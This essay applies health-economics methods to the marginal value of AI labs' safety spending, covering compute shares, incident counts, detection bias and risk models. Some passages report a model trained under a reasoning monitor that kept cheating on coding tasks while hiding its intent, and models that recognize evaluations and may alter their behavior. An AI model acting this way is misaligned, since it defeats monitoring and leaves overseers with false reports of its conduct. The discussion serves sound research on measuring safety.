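# Are AI labs getting little for their last dollar of safety spending? Measuring marginal returns with the methods of health economics

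## What "flat of the curve" means in medicine and at an AI lab

In health economics, the "flat of the curve" is the range of spending where one more dollar of medical care barely improves health. The curve plots health against spending. It climbs steeply at first, because early money goes to the treatments that do the most good, and then it levels off. A health system on the flat part could spend less and its patients would hardly be worse off.

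AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, also spend money to prevent harm. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and their competitors pay to test their models, monitor how people use them, employ human reviewers and do safety research. Total spending doesn't show whether a lab should spend more, because that depends on how much harm the next dollar would prevent. Health economists have studied the same kind of question for about half a century.

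### From missiles to medicine

The economist Alain Enthoven applied the idea to nuclear weapons before he applied it to hospitals. He went to the Pentagon in 1961 as a civilian adviser to the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara. In a mid-1980s American Heritage interview, *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, he explained that a graph of targets destroyed against dollars spent flattens because, beyond some number of missiles, no targets worth hitting remain.

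The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the strategy of those years gives figures from *How Much Is Enough?*, the 1971 book by Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith. Pentagon analysts estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads, fired in retaliation, would destroy 59 percent of Soviet industry and kill 15 percent of the population. Two hundred would destroy 72 percent of industry and kill 21 percent of the population. The second hundred would add 13 percentage points of industrial damage, compared with 59 for the first hundred.

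Enthoven moved into health economics after joining the board of Georgetown University, whose medical center was a major financial problem. Doctors reminded him of admirals because both were highly trained and thought their work too important for considerations of money. *"Flat of the curve" healthcare* (Smith, 2015) credits Enthoven with the phrase, while *Comparative Effectiveness and Health Care Spending* (Weinstein and Skinner, 2010) cites a 1974 book by Victor Fuchs, another health economist.

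The phrase reflects a pattern in national statistics. Schoder and Zweifel (2011) report in *Flat-of-the-curve medicine* that average health spending in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from 3.8 to 8.9 percent of GDP between 1960 and 2004, while life expectancy at birth rose from 68.4 to 78.5 years. That gain was large, but it slowed. In the United States, life expectancy grew by 0.3 percent a year up to 1980 and by 0.19 percent a year after that, while health spending kept growing at 7.7 percent a year.

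The United States also did poorly compared with its peers. Garber and Skinner (2008), in *Is American Health Care Uniquely Inefficient?*, compared it with six other rich countries. Americans spent 40 percent more per person on health care than the average of those countries in 1970 and 90 percent more in 2004. Over the same years, American life expectancy fell from 99 to 97 percent of the peer average. These figures don't prove that the extra money bought nothing, because populations also differ in health. Americans are more likely than the English to be obese or diabetic, for instance, and such differences lower a country's results at every level of spending.

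### Average and marginal return

Economists use a production function, which relates inputs to the best outcome they can produce. In a hospital the inputs are doctors, nurses, beds, drugs and scanners, and the outcome is usually survival or years of life. Chandra and Skinner (2011), in *Technology Growth and Expenditure Growth in Health Care*, write the chance of survival as s(x), where x is medical spending. They assume s′(x) ≥ 0 and s″(x) < 0, so more spending never lowers the chance of survival, but each further dollar helps less than the one before.

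The marginal return is the slope, s′(x). The average return is (s(x) − s(0))/x, the total improvement over no care divided by total spending. On the flat of the curve, the slope is close to zero, but the average return may still be high.

The two can differ widely. Suppose an AI lab would have 100 incidents a year if it spent nothing on safety.

| Safety budget | Incidents prevented | Average per million dollars | Last 10 million, per million dollars |
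|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 40 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| $20 million | 60 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| $30 million | 65 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

At $30 million, the lab pays an average of about $460,000 for each incident it prevents, but $2 million for each of the last five. If an incident does $1 million of damage, the budget as a whole saves more than it costs, but the last third of it loses money. The last third would also save more than it costs if each incident did $5 million of damage.

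Economists therefore distinguish two kinds of efficiency. Productive efficiency means getting the best possible outcome from the inputs. Allocative efficiency means that the last dollar does as much good here as it would elsewhere. In Chandra and Skinner's model, spending is at the right level when the cost of one more healthy year of life, 1/s′(x), equals what people are willing to pay for it. People will pay more as they get richer. In Chandra and Skinner's illustration, doubling incomes more than quadruples what people will pay for health, because a third car matters less to them than more time to live. A rich country may thus have good reason to keep spending even when each extra dollar improves health only slightly. Similarly, a lab whose model could contribute to a catastrophe may have good reason to pay a great deal for a small reduction in risk.

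A treatment can be useful even when more of it adds little benefit for the extra cost. Weinstein and Skinner report that screening for cervical cancer every year instead of every two years costs about $800,000 for each additional life-year gained. A lab could likewise ask how much it gains by rerunning a set of tests on every minor update of a model instead of less often.

### Four situations that look alike

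Suppose one lab spends $20 million on safety and another spends $40 million, and each prevents 60 of 100 incidents. An outsider who knows only these figures can't tell why the second lab spends twice as much for the same result. Garber and Skinner faced this problem when comparing Britain and the United States, which had similar results on many measures of health although Britain spent less than half as much. Their diagram shows two possible explanations. Both countries may be on the same curve of health against spending, with the United States further along its flat part, or the United States may be on a lower curve that is still rising. The observed points are the same in both cases, and researchers usually see only one point on each country's curve at a time.

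If the two labs share a curve that is flat between $20 million and $40 million, the bigger spender could halve its budget and still prevent 60 incidents. The remedy is to buy less and use the money elsewhere. Garber and Skinner doubt that American medicine is on a flat curve, because even wealthy regions and their doctors would be unlikely to spend so much on care that brings no benefit. Research on Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, supports their doubt. A study quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Not on the flat of the curve* found that using 10 percent more care was associated with 8.4 percent lower mortality.

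Schoder and Zweifel got a different result for 24 OECD countries, estimating that spending above $2,116 per person no longer added to life expectancy at age 60. The average country spent $3,436 in 2005. The two results concern different populations and outcomes, so they could both be right. Schoder and Zweifel also did not conclude that the excess was wasted. In their data, 10 percent more spending went with a 0.42 percent smaller spread in age at death, and people who dislike risk will pay for that even if the average age at death stays the same. The equivalent at a lab would be spending that leaves the usual number of incidents unchanged but makes a disastrous year less likely.

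Now suppose that the bigger spender gets less from every dollar, so that its first $20 million prevents 35 incidents and the full $40 million prevents 60. Halving its budget would then allow 25 more incidents. Weinstein and Skinner describe how a health system ends up in this position. It neglects cheap, effective care such as blood pressure drugs and help with quitting smoking, then recovers some of the lost health benefits through expensive procedures. In 2006 Medicare spent $16,351 per enrollee in Miami, against a national average of $8,304. Weinstein and Skinner warn that cutting Miami's spending to the average might hurt patients there if providers dropped effective treatments along with useless ones. Such a system needs a different mix of services.

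The health economist Frakt argues in *A very simple argument* that American medicine cannot simply be on the flat part of the curve. The curve, or production function, shows the best outcome for each level of spending. A system that gives some patients care they do not need, while others go without care that would help them, is not getting the best outcome for its money, so it lies below the curve. Garber and Skinner cite evidence of both failings. One study found that a typical primary care visit provided only half of the recommended care, and another found that spinal fusion surgery gave marginal relief with more complications than conservative treatment.

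Frakt's argument is sound for the best attainable curve. But a wasteful system has its own curve, and Weinstein and Skinner point out that it too can reach the point where spending more gains almost nothing. A lab could both spend money in the wrong places and get no benefit from spending more there.

Uneven coverage can also make spending look wasteful. Suppose the lab in the table has two products, each with 100 potential incidents. If it spends $30 million on one and $10 million on the other, it prevents 65 incidents on the first and 40 on the second, for a total of 105. Spending $20 million on each would prevent 120. The lab prevents 15 fewer incidents than it could, even though each team gets the most out of its own budget. Garber and Skinner make this point about countries where some groups receive far more care than others.

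More spending can also do harm. If $30 million prevents 65 incidents and $40 million prevents only 60, the last $10 million did harm, and the lab should withdraw it even if the money were free. The Incidental Economist's *The health care production function* explains that this commonly happens in medicine when a treatment works for suitable patients and doctors then extend it to everyone, which raises costs and worsens outcomes. Smith writes that Enthoven thought he saw this in coronary bypass surgery. The remedy is to limit the treatment to the patients it helps, which may mean keeping much of it. At a lab, monitoring software that raises too many false alarms could do similar harm if reviewers began to dismiss alerts without reading them.

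Harm and benefit may also cancel out. Weinstein and Skinner describe a study of colon cancer in which high-spending areas gave more inappropriate chemotherapy and also more of the highly appropriate kind. Overall results in those areas were no different from results elsewhere, so the extra spending seemed to do nothing when judged by the totals alone.

New technology causes the opposite error, because it keeps moving the curve up. Say a lab spends $20 million one year and prevents 60 incidents, then spends $30 million the next year and prevents 80. Each extra million seems to have prevented two incidents. But if better tools arrived in between, so that $20 million would have prevented 76 incidents in the second year, the extra $10 million prevented only four, or 0.4 per million. Garber and Skinner illustrate this with one curve for 1988 and a higher one for 2008. The line joining the observed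 points for the two years is steeper than the 2008 curve is at the 2008 point.

They apply this to American data. If medicine is credited with half of the gain in life expectancy, the cost of an added year of life for a 45-year-old rose from about $64,000 in the 1970s to $247,000 in the 1990s. Because these are averages over a rising cost curve, the marginal cost must have been higher still. Cheap drugs such as aspirin accounted for 20 percent of the fall in US cardiovascular deaths between 1980 and 2000, and high-technology procedures such as bypass surgery and stents for 7 percent.

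A health system can therefore be on the flat part of the curve every year and still improve, because each year's curve is higher than the last. Buying less of the existing treatments would do little harm to health, while cutting the research that raises the curve could do a great deal. New technology sometimes reduces spending too. Cutler and Klarnet (2026), in *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?*, find that US health spending was 18.0 percent of GDP in 2024, while forecasts from 2010 implied 21.2 percent. They attribute about a fifth of the difference to technology that saves money, such as medicines that prevent acute illness.

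### What an AI lab buys

A lab's equivalents of doctors, drugs and scanners are its safety inputs, the things it pays for to reduce harm.

| Safety input | What it does | Harm it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves | Release of a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had noticed, such as skill at breaking into computer systems |
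| Red teaming | Testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail | Misuse through weaknesses that attackers would otherwise find first |
| Monitoring | Software checks how people use a model, and what the model does when it works on its own, for signs of trouble | Fraud, hacking or unauthorized actions that would continue unseen |
| Human review | People examine the cases that software flags and decide whether to block them | Abuse that automated checks misjudge, and wrongful blocking of honest users |
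| Safety research | Staff and computing power go into better ways to train, test and control models | Harm from future models that present methods cannot handle |

Evaluations and red teaming resemble diagnostic tests because they prevent harm only if someone acts on the results. Garber and Skinner describe how Britain sharply restricted the number of CT scanners in the 1990s, so fewer lung cancer patients were scanned before surgery and surgeons were more likely to operate on people whose cancer was inoperable. The scans were valuable because they changed the decision to operate. A lab that would release its model whatever an evaluation found gets no such return from the evaluation.

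The return on one input also depends on the others. Weinstein and Skinner note that a hospital gains less from coronary catheterization if it already gives heart attack patients the right medicines. Extra human reviewers may likewise add little if monitoring software is very good, or so poor that it sends them nothing useful.

Treatments vary widely in effectiveness. Chandra and Skinner contrast HIV drugs, which work very well and few people without the virus would take, with stents, the mesh tubes that hold arteries open. Stents bring large benefits in the first hours after a heart attack but doubtful ones for many patients with stable chest pain. Other treatments, such as extra intensive-care days for the chronically ill, are more doubtful still, with little evidence behind them. Much of the improvement in health comes from the highly effective treatments, while the doubtful ones account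 for much of the growth in cost. A lab's safety budget may be just as mixed, with one input on the flat of the curve and another underfunded.

Whether AI labs spend too little on safety is too broad a question to answer without specifying the input, the lab, the current level of spending and the harm. For example, if a lab has 20 people reviewing suspicious accounts and hires one more, how many more cases of fraud will it stop in a year? Even this question is hard to answer, because someone has to count frauds that did not happen.

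### Where the medical comparison is weak

Health economists have far more cases to compare than anyone studying AI labs. Schoder and Zweifel followed 24 countries over 46 years. Perhaps a dozen companies train models near the frontier, and several are only a few years old. With so few, a researcher can hardly separate the effect of safety spending from the other differences between labs.

AI models also change much faster than patients do. A trial of a heart drug stays informative for decades because hearts stay much the same. Labs release new models every few months, and a new model may have abilities that the old tests didn't cover. That can push the curve down, so that the same spending prevents fewer incidents. If a lab doubles its spending and still prevents 60 incidents, the extra money may look wasted even though the lab would have prevented only 40 without it. Medicine has a milder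 version of this problem. Rising diabetes and obesity offset 17 percent of the fall in American cardiovascular deaths that Garber and Skinner describe.

Doctors can count deaths from heart disease, but some of the harms that people fear most from AI, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, have never occurred. A graph of these harms against safety spending would be flat at zero whether the spending was useless or essential. Researchers therefore have to use a surrogate outcome, a measure such as a test score that stands in for the harm itself. Medicine shows the risk of relying on surrogates such as cholesterol levels. Garber and Skinner report that by 2006 the expensive drug ezetimibe made up 15 percent of US sales of cholesterol-lowering drugs, although direct evidence that it reduced cardiovascular disease was lacking.

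Finally, a fraudster stopped by one safeguard can look for a way around it or switch to another lab's model, which a tumor cannot do. A safeguard's measured return may therefore fade within weeks, or reflect harm that has only moved elsewhere. Defense, Enthoven's first subject, is closer to AI in this respect, because the Soviet Union could respond to whatever the Pentagon bought. In the early 1960s McNamara approved an extra factory for Minuteman missiles that planners expected never to use. Measured by missiles built, the factory would have returned nothing, but Enthoven regarded it as insurance against a larger Soviet force than anyone expected, and as much cheaper than building the missiles in advance.

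## What labs spend on safety and which outcomes can be counted

To estimate the marginal return on a lab's safety work, a researcher needs to know what the lab spent and how much harm followed. Labs have begun to publish partial data on both, but the spending figures are rough, and the counts of harm can rise when safety work succeeds.

### Safety's share of compute

Compute, the industry's word for computing power, is the largest expense of a frontier lab. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and where its compute goes. Safety work took about 6 percent of research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, and AI-driven research took about 12 percent,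 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

Research compute is only part of the total, because a lab also runs its models for customers. The missing figure comes from the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, who draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that the company filed on October 26 in order to sell shares to the public. Gan finds that paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38 percent in 2025. At least 73 percent therefore went to everything else. If all of that was research, safety's share of total compute was

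0.06 × 0.73 ≈ 0.044,

or a little over 4 percent.

Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four percent of that would be about $400 million. The more relevant figure for marginal returns is the cost of moving one more percentage point of research compute into safety, which would be roughly $73 million a quarter.

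The true share could easily be 3 percent or 8 percent. The 73 percent includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, and if research made up only half of all compute, safety would get 3 percent. But the 6 percent is a share of research, so it may leave out software that screens customers' requests for misuse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a format for compute disclosures, with invented figures that give such software 4 percent of all compute. Adding that would almost double the estimate, to about 8 percent.

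The calculation also multiplies a share of compute in one July week by a share of dollars over the six months before it. Gan notes that the weekly figure depends on best-effort labels. The week may also be unrepresentative, because a lab's training runs start and stop. If the other 94 percent of research compute had fallen by half that week, the same safety work would have made up 11 percent. Readers can't check the result against Anthropic's accounts, because the company treats compute as one pool and, according to the filing Gan quotes, assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

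Safety's share of a lab's spending can also stay constant while the dollar amount grows quickly. Gan reports that Anthropic's quarterly compute and infrastructure expense rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. If safety took 4.4 percent of that throughout, its compute budget quadrupled from about $61 million to about $245 million a quarter. Whether the share or the dollar amount is the better measure depends on whether a lab with stronger models and more users needs proportionately more safety work to stay equally safe, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

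Public pledges have the same weakness. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling superhuman AI. Its compute spending has since roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a fifth of its 2023 compute budget is less than 1 percent of its 2026 budget. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6 percent, but the third is a share of budgets rather than compute and includes ethical use as well as safety.

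### Work that serves two purposes

Some research makes a model both safer and more useful. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, helps it respect a user's limits and also makes it a better product. Dean and Larsen would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. They want to verify that a lab has slowed its capability research, and a looser rule would let the lab relabel that research as safety. Applied to safety spending, their rule gives a minimum estimate, while counting all work with some safety benefit would give a maximum that could be much higher.

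Economists call spending that serves more than one purpose a joint cost. Accountants can split a joint cost using different formulas, but for a marginal return it is sensible to count only what the lab spends because of safety and would not have spent otherwise. If a lab would pay $50 million to train a model to follow instructions anyway, and pays $8 million more so that it also refuses dangerous requests, the safety input is $8 million. If the extra work also makes the model more capable, any harm from the added capability is subtracted from the estimated benefit.

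Dean and Larsen describe records that would make such estimates possible. The lab would log each job with its owner, chips, running time and data, and AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs. The lab would then publish totals, for example every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, and an independent auditor would check them. Publishing every two weeks would give 26 observations a year for each lab instead of a single week. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to mislead the auditor. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error would be larger than the whole estimate for safety.

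Compute records would still miss work done mostly by people, such as human review. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the September figures, reports Anthropic's caution that the compute share doesn't show the company's total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. If a lab employed 200 safety researchers at an average cost of $1 million a year, it would spend $50 million a quarter that no compute log would show.

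Staff counts are even scarcer, and they often come from former employees. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that a group of about 30 people working on the safety of advanced AI had shrunk to about 16. Such a figure depends on who is counted. An engineer who builds monitoring software may be on a security team, and many reviewers of flagged conversations may work for contractors.

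Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of effort. IT之家 reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Two labs with 50 safety researchers each may now do very different amounts of safety work, depending on how many AI agents each researcher directs.

### Public counts and reporting duties

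The best-known public count of AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, take these figures from the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical report. They consider the figures severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only for serious ones. They also read the increase as a sign that deployment is moving faster than safety work.

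That reading doesn't follow from the counts alone. Incidents more than doubled in two years, but if use of AI tripled, the rate per use fell. Journalists also look harder for AI stories than they did in 2023. Most of the harms in such records have little to do with the work that a frontier lab's safety budget pays for. More red teaming of a chatbot would not have prevented wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, insecure smart toys or an insurer's alleged use of an algorithm to deny care to older patients, all examples that Williams and Scurrell give.

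Some harms are never counted because no single event marks them. Williams and Scurrell point to emotional dependence on an AI companion and the loss of skills a person no longer practices, both of which build up over months. Many organizations would miss sudden failures too, because fewer than half of those that run AI systems actively monitor them for accuracy, drift and misuse. Among small firms, only 9 percent do.

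Mandatory reporting should be more systematic. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

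The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights.

These duties will produce few cases per lab, because most fraud and most episodes in which an agent exceeds its instructions fall below the thresholds. California's office must also combine and anonymize the reports before it publishes its annual summaries, the first of which is due in 2027. That protects the reporting companies, but nobody outside the office will be able to match a lab's incidents with its spending. A researcher would need the kind of confidential access that health economists often negotiate for patient records.

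### Why better oversight can look like more harm

Even complete access to a lab's incident records would not remove detection bias. A lab can record only the incidents it finds, and several safety inputs exist to find them.

Say a lab has 100 incidents a year and detects 20 percent of them, so it records 20. It then spends more on monitoring. The new system stops some misuse early and deters some more, so incidents fall to 70. The system also detects half of those 70, so the lab records 35. Recorded incidents have risen by 75 percent even though actual incidents have fallen by 30 percent.

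The recorded count is N × d, where N is the true number of incidents and d is the fraction detected. The count rises whenever d grows by a larger factor than N shrinks. Here d rose by a factor of 2.5 and N shrank by a factor of 1.4. Conversely, if a lab cuts its budget and dismisses its reviewers, recorded incidents may fall at once because fewer are detected, making it seem that the reviewers contributed nothing.

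Hospitals have the same problem with blood clots after surgery. *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure* (Bilimoria et al., 2013) compared nearly 2,800 American hospitals. Those that followed the guidelines for preventing clots most closely had slightly higher clot rates. Clot rates varied much more with how often hospitals scanned for clots than with how closely they followed the guidelines. Doctors found 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients in the quarter of hospitals that ordered the fewest scans, and 13.5 in the quarter that ordered the most. A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate might therefore have chosen one that did few scans.

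Red teamers can estimate d by staging violations and counting how many the monitoring catches. If it catches 40 of 50, d is about 0.8, and dividing the recorded count by 0.8 gives an estimate of the true count. But staged violations may be easier to spot than real ones.

Epidemiologists also estimate totals by comparing two independent sources. If monitoring finds 60 incidents and outsiders report 30, including 20 that monitoring had also found, then monitoring caught about two thirds of the outsiders' incidents. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total is 90. This estimate is too low if both sources tend to find the same conspicuous cases. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organizations who would verify its safety practices and report incidents, and they could serve as the second source. Their arrival will itself raise the count, so comparing the years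 before and after will require an adjustment.

A simpler remedy is to count only harms that come to light whatever the lab does, as hospitals count deaths. A bank will notice a large theft even if the AI company doesn't. But severe harms like this are rare, so a study that counts only them will have little data.

### From counts to rates

Counts also need a denominator, and for agents a natural one is hours of work. A lab with 20 incidents in 10 million agent-hours has a rate of 2 per million. If it has 30 incidents in 30 million agent-hours the next year, its rate has fallen to 1 per million, even though it had more incidents.

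Anthropic is one lab that can produce such rates. IT之家 reports that the company analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026. A system that checks actions before agents carry them out blocked about one in 47,000 decisions, or at least 20,000 in the month. A second system examines finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

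The block rate counts harm avoided rather than harm that occurred, and it could rise because agents behave worse or because the lab has made the filter more sensitive. The denominator can also shift, since a newer model may split the same task into twice as many decisions, which would halve the rate without making anyone safer. Using hours as the denominator has a similar flaw if agents work faster each year. The number of active accounts may be a better denominator for fraud, and the number of test runs for dangerous behavior in testing.

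A lab could measure marginal returns more directly using the cases sent to human reviewers. It could record which of the 50 weekly cases, ranked by priority, turn out to be real problems. If a fifth of the cases near the bottom of the list are real problems, an additional reviewer would probably find more. If the last 20 cases are almost always harmless, human review is close to the flat of the curve, given the current quality of the flags.

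### When the measured sign improves and people die

When real harms are too rare to count, researchers use surrogate outcomes such as test scores. The standard warning about them in medicine is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular extra heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, so many doctors prescribed them.

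CAST tested whether the drugs also saved lives. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed in a preliminary phase, so the surrogate had already improved in all of them. The investigators then gave 755 patients a drug and 743 a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5 percent), as Echt and colleagues reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991).

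Extra heartbeats did predict death, but it was a mistake to assume that any treatment that removed them would also remove the danger. A surrogate is safe to use only if the treatment affects the outcome through the surrogate and has no important effect by another route. The two drugs evidently had such an effect, since deaths from irregular heart rhythms, which they were meant to prevent, rose from 16 to 43.

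In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the signs became rarer, but under strong pressure the model kept cheating and stopped writing about it. A lab that judged this training by the monitor's reports would have recorded a success, even though the training had made the cheating harder to find.

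Safety test scores can also mislead by reflecting a model's general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks, the standardized tests on which labs compare their models, measure anything separate from that ability. They combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then correlated these scores with the models' safety scores. Many of the correlations were high. For instance, more capable models generally did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They were rated more dangerous, however, on a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

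A safety score that rises with capability will rise every year whether or not the lab spends anything on safety. If a researcher plots it against a growing safety budget, the spending will seem to have caused the improvement. Scores for dangerous knowledge get worse as capability grows, so spending that only keeps them steady will seem wasted. In both cases the researcher should compare each model's score with what its general capability would predict. A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful, since a model that makes fewer mistakes because it is more capable does less of some kinds of harm.

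Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would correctly pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that recognizes an evaluation may be able to suppress the behavior being measured, which heart patients cannot do with their extra beats during an examination. If it does, spending more on tests of the same kind would add little information about how the model behaves in use.

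### How many incidents a study needs

A lab that has solved all these problems and can count its real incidents accurately may still have too few for adequate statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent.

If incidents occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the expected count. Let a lab expect λ incidents in a period without some safety input and λ/2 with it. The expected difference is λ/2. The variance of the difference is λ + λ/2 = 1.5λ, so its standard error is √(1.5λ). To have 80 percent power in a test at the usual 5 percent significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors:

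λ/2 = 2.8 × √(1.5λ), which gives λ ≈ 47.

The study needs about 47 expected incidents without the input and 23 or 24 with it. For a proportional reduction r, the expected number needed without the input is λ = 7.85 × (2 − r)/r².

| Reduction in incidents | Expected incidents without the input | Expected incidents with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 47 | 24 |
| 25 percent | 220 | 165 |
| 10 percent | 1,490 | 1,340 |

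A marginal change to a safety budget will rarely halve the number of incidents, and smaller reductions take longer to detect. In the invented example of the lab with 100 potential incidents, raising the safety budget from $20 million to $30 million cut the number that occurred from 40 a year to 35, a reduction of 12.5 percent. Detecting that reduction would take about 940 expected incidents at the lower budget, so the lab would have to keep each budget in place for almost 24 years.

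One flaw can cause many incidents at once, when criminals share a trick or agents copy each other's behavior. If this clustering makes the variance three times as large as the Poisson formula assumes, the study needs three times as many incidents to detect a halving, about 140 instead of 47. If the lab detects only half of its incidents, twice as many must occur for it to record the required number.

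A small study that finds no effect is weak evidence that spending has reached the flat of the curve. If the lab counted 40 incidents one year and 35 the next, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change would run from a 44 percent reduction to a 38 percent increase. The extra $10 million might have prevented many incidents, had no effect or caused more of them.

Surrogates are attractive because they are much more common than the harms they stand in for. With 20,000 blocked actions a month, Anthropic could detect a change of about 3 percent in the rate from one month to the next, if the blocks were independent. It could detect only a much larger change in actual thefts or injuries. But the events that a lab can count in large numbers tend to be those with the least certain connection to serious harm.

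### Harms that have never happened

Counting does not work for catastrophes. If a dozen labs have each operated for five years without causing one, the record covers 60 lab-years with zero events. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the annual rate at 3 divided by the number of lab-years observed, which here is 5 percent. The record is therefore consistent with an annual risk per lab anywhere from zero to 5 percent, and almost anyone would find 5 percent intolerable.

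Comparing labs could not show which safety inputs reduce the risk of catastrophe. If that risk were 1 percent per lab per year, a study would need about 4,700 lab-years with an input and as many without it to detect that the input halved the risk. Nobody would want to run such a study, because about 47 catastrophes would be expected in the lab-years without the input.

Engineers who study nuclear accidents break the path to disaster into steps and measure the steps that occur more often than the disaster itself. Researchers can do the same for a pandemic started with a model's help. Someone must try to get the model's assistance, the safeguards must fail, the answer must give the person an ability they lacked, and the attack must then succeed. Red teamers can measure the second step directly. If safeguards fail in 10 percent of attempts, testing the old and new versions about 470 times each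 would be enough to detect a fall to 5 percent.

Halving a safeguard's failure rate halves the whole risk only if the other steps toward harm stay the same. A determined attacker may also try many times. If the safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88 percent chance of getting through at least once. Halving the failure rate to 5 percent lowers that chance to 64 percent, a reduction of only about a quarter. To estimate how many deaths this would prevent, a researcher would also have to know how many such attackers there are and how often an answer from the model would make the difference between a failed attack and a successful one. No incident record contains either number.

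## Economic models of how much extra safety spending buys

Nobody can directly measure how safety spending changes the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, so economists have built models. These economists assume a relation between safety work and harm, put numbers into it and calculate what more spending would achieve. The results depend heavily on the assumed relation, and many of the numbers are based on judgment.

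### Safety knowledge and the chance of catastrophe

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan models one lab during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. The period lasts 18 months at full speed. The lab puts 50 percent of its compute into research on stronger models, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

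Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. This knowledge multiplies the hazard, the monthly rate at which the catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred yet, by e^(−S). Each increase of 0.69 in S therefore halves the hazard. If s is safety's share of compute, S grows each month by

0.086 × y(s), where y(s) = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(s/0.05).

The first half of y is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab learns by studying the models it has already released. The second half has diminishing returns: the lab must quadruple its safety share to double this half. With a 5 percent share, y is 1. With 10 percent it is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1.41 = 1.21, so doubling the share from 5 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth. With 20 percent, y is 1/2 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.5.

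After 18 months at 5 percent, S is 18 × 0.086 = 1.55. Since e^(−1.55) is 0.21, the hazard at the end is 21 percent of what it would be without any safety knowledge. To find the risk over the whole period, Gan adds up the hazard month by month to get a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan's formulas give these results if the extra safety compute comes from customers, so that development is no slower:

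| Safety share of compute | Learning rate y | Final hazard, relative to no safety knowledge | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1 | 21 percent | 75 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.21 | 15 percent | 65 percent |
| 20 percent | 1.5 | 10 percent | 51 percent |
| 25 percent | 1.62 | 8 percent | 46 percent |

Each added percentage point of compute lowers the probability by about 2 points when the share is between 5 and 10 percent, and by about 1 point when it is between 20 and 25 percent, so returns diminish but remain well above zero.

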